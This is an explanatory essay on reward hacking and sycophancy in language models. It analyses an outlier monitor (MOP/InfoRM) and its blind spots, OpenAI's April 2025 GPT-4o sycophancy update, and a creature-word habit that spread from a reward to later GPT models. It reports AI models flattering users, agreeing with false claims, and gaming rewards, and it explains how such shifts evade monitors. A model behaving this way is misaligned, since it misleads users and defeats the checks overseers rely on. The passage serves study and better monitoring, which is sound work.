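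As a check on the method, GPT-4 identified reward hacking in the responses of four trained policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across 15 datasets, the responses it identified generally lay far from the reference responses, while the others stayed close. The plots of these results show a clear separation but don't give a rate of missed cases or false alarms. When the policies trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. With Llama 2 7B, stopping at that point gave better win rates than either continuing or training with a KL penalty. An engineer can therefore train against another reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor. The vectors still have to come from InfoRM, because outliers inside an ordinary reward model did not reliably indicate hacking.

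The instructions to GPT-4 covered only severe repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant text. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that MOP detects flattery, overconfidence or agreement with false claims, and there is reason to doubt that it would. In the running example, training can raise agreement from 30 to 98 percent, but each agreeing answer still resembles answers that the reference policy often gave, so none has to be an outlier.

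MOP can miss a large shift if it affects only one direction. With 128 numbers per response, the squared distance of ordinary responses averages 128, and the threshold is about 168. If a bias moved every response by three standard deviations in one direction, the average would rise only to 137, and MOP would rise from 1 to about 4 percent. Comparing the average vector of 1,000 responses with the reference average would easily detect this shift. But neither test can distinguish a harmful change from an improvement.

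Miao and colleagues also shape the reward by subtracting a multiple of the distance. Using Llama 2 7B, they compared the resulting policy with one trained on the same reward model with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred their policy's answers in 57.0 percent of comparisons and the KL policy's in 13.0 percent. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30.0 and 24.2 percent. But a low MOP is much weaker evidence that the policy is sound once the distance is part of the reward, because training then pushes MOP down directly.

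### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed the company's release tests. OpenAI trains its chat models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

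Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably increased the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes to a reward can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose the original reward scores agreement with a false claim 0.5 points below correction, and each of three changes raises the score for agreement by 0.2. If the reference model agrees 30 percent of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 0.3 percent of the time before the changes and 2 percent after any one of them. After all three, agreement scores 0.1 above correction, and the policy agrees 54 percent of the time. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

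The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

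The A/B tests were not independent of the new reward, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users rate flattery highly, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, a flattering model will do well on both the reward and the tests.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

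OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. A separate sycophancy test is the most direct remedy, because it doesn't depend on whether users enjoy the answers.

### What one company's account can establish

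OpenAI's account is good evidence about its own procedures, because the company knew which tests it had run and had little reason to invent an embarrassing decision to overrule its testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, but he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

The account is much weaker evidence about which change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have contributed. The rollback removed every change at once, so it shows that the update was responsible but not which part of it. Isolating the effect of the user ratings would require comparing the update with the same update trained without them, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also gives no rates of sycophancy before or after the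 update.

It is also unclear whether this was a reward-model error in the usual sense. A model trained on user ratings might have generalised wrongly from them, or it might have accurately predicted that users would like flattery. In the second case, a more accurate reward model would not have helped, because the ratings were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted.

### Goblins in later models

A second case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), shows in more detail how a small preference in a reward can spread. OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI checked these words only because a safety researcher had noticed them and asked for them to be included in a search for verbal habits.

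The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. Responses from an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with these words higher. This is close to the covariance test in practice, since it compares the scores of the policy's own responses with and without a feature.

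OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, the words became more common by almost the same proportion in responses with and without those instructions. Some of the models' outputs also became fine-tuning data for later models, which could strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples of the words, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4.

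The evidence for a specific cause is stronger here than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a reward and measured its preference. But creature metaphors may only have accompanied the playful style that the reward was meant to encourage, just as "AI" accompanied good answers in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in otherwise identical responses would show whether the word itself raised the reward. The 76.2 percent figure also gives the direction of the preference but not its size.

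OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the words then became less common in GPT-5.4. This decline does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the instructions to write playfully disappeared too. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of its data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit in that model.

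Monitoring after release can find rare habits that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a word appears in one response in 10,000 and becomes 175 percent more common. A test set of 1,000 responses would probably not contain the word before or after the change. In a million responses from the released model, the count would rise from about 100 to 275.

The choice of baseline also matters when models learn from their predecessors' outputs. The reference policy may already have the habit before reinforcement learning begins, so comparing the trained model with it would miss the inherited part. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase, since a rise of 20 percent per generation makes a word about 2.5 times as common after five generations. Comparing every generation with the same older model would show the accumulated change.
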